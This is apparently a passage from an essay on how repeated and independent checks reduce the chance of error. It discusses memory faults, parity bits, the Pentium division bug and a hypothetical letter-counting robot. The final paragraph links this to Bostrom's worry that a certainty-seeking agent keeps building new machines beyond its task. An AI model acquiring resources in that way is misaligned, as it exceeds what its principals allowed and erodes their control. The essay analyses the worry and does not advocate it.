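Using Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at about $2.6\times10^{-13}$ if the program stays in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, this fault is as likely as a mistake by the test itself, so the remaining 43 rounds achieve very little. The final chance of a wrong answer is more than $2^{80}$ times the intended one.

A long run of passes can even be a bad sign. Gunn and colleagues mention an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict, and show that this rule could make statistical sense if unanimity suggested a biased trial. The robot might face a similar problem if a working checker wrongly rejected a correct count 10 per cent of the time. After four passes in a row, the chance of an error would be about 0.0000016. After 100, it would be back up to 0.8 per cent, because a working checker would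 almost never pass the same count that many times and the shared fault would be the more likely explanation.

An independent checker helps only if the faults it avoids are common enough. In the original example, after two passes, a third check by the same robot is worth 0.000024 and one by an independent machine is worth 0.000025. If the probability of the shared fault were 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the independent check would be worth about 0.00012, five times as much as another check by the same robot.

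It can be hard to make checks independent. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes a 1993 Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong. Thomas Nicely discovered the fault in 1994 while calculating a mathematical constant, and the same mistakes then appeared in several different programs, which couldn't check one another because they relied on the same chip. *Accepted proofs* considers it highly unlikely that several different systems would make an error at the same point in a proof.

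Gunn and colleagues recommend protecting the memory, for example by adding a parity bit to each group of bits to reveal when a single bit has changed. Checking parity ten times a second would lower the chance of a wrong answer after a month to about $2^{-108}$, and stronger error-correcting codes would make the risk from memory errors negligible. One parity bit for every eight bits of data requires an eighth more memory, whereas a fully independent checker requires another machine.

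For a single batch of letters, it may not be worth paying for either protected memory or extra checks. After three passes, removing all remaining doubt would be worth only 0.0000023 of the goal's value, or about £2 if the goal were worth £1 million. But protected memory would also reduce the risk in every later job, while the robot has to pay for extra checks each time.

An agent that loses nothing by using resources can still gain by building more machines. A second machine whose shared fault is independent of the first's would lower the minimum chance of an error from about $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-10}$, and a third would lower it to about $10^{-14}$. Each machine reduces the chance of error by far less than the one before, but it still reduces it. This is the form of Bostrom's worry that is hardest to dismiss, because such an agent has little reason to repeat the same count but would keep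 building new kinds of checker unless it expected them to share the old faults or do more harm than good.
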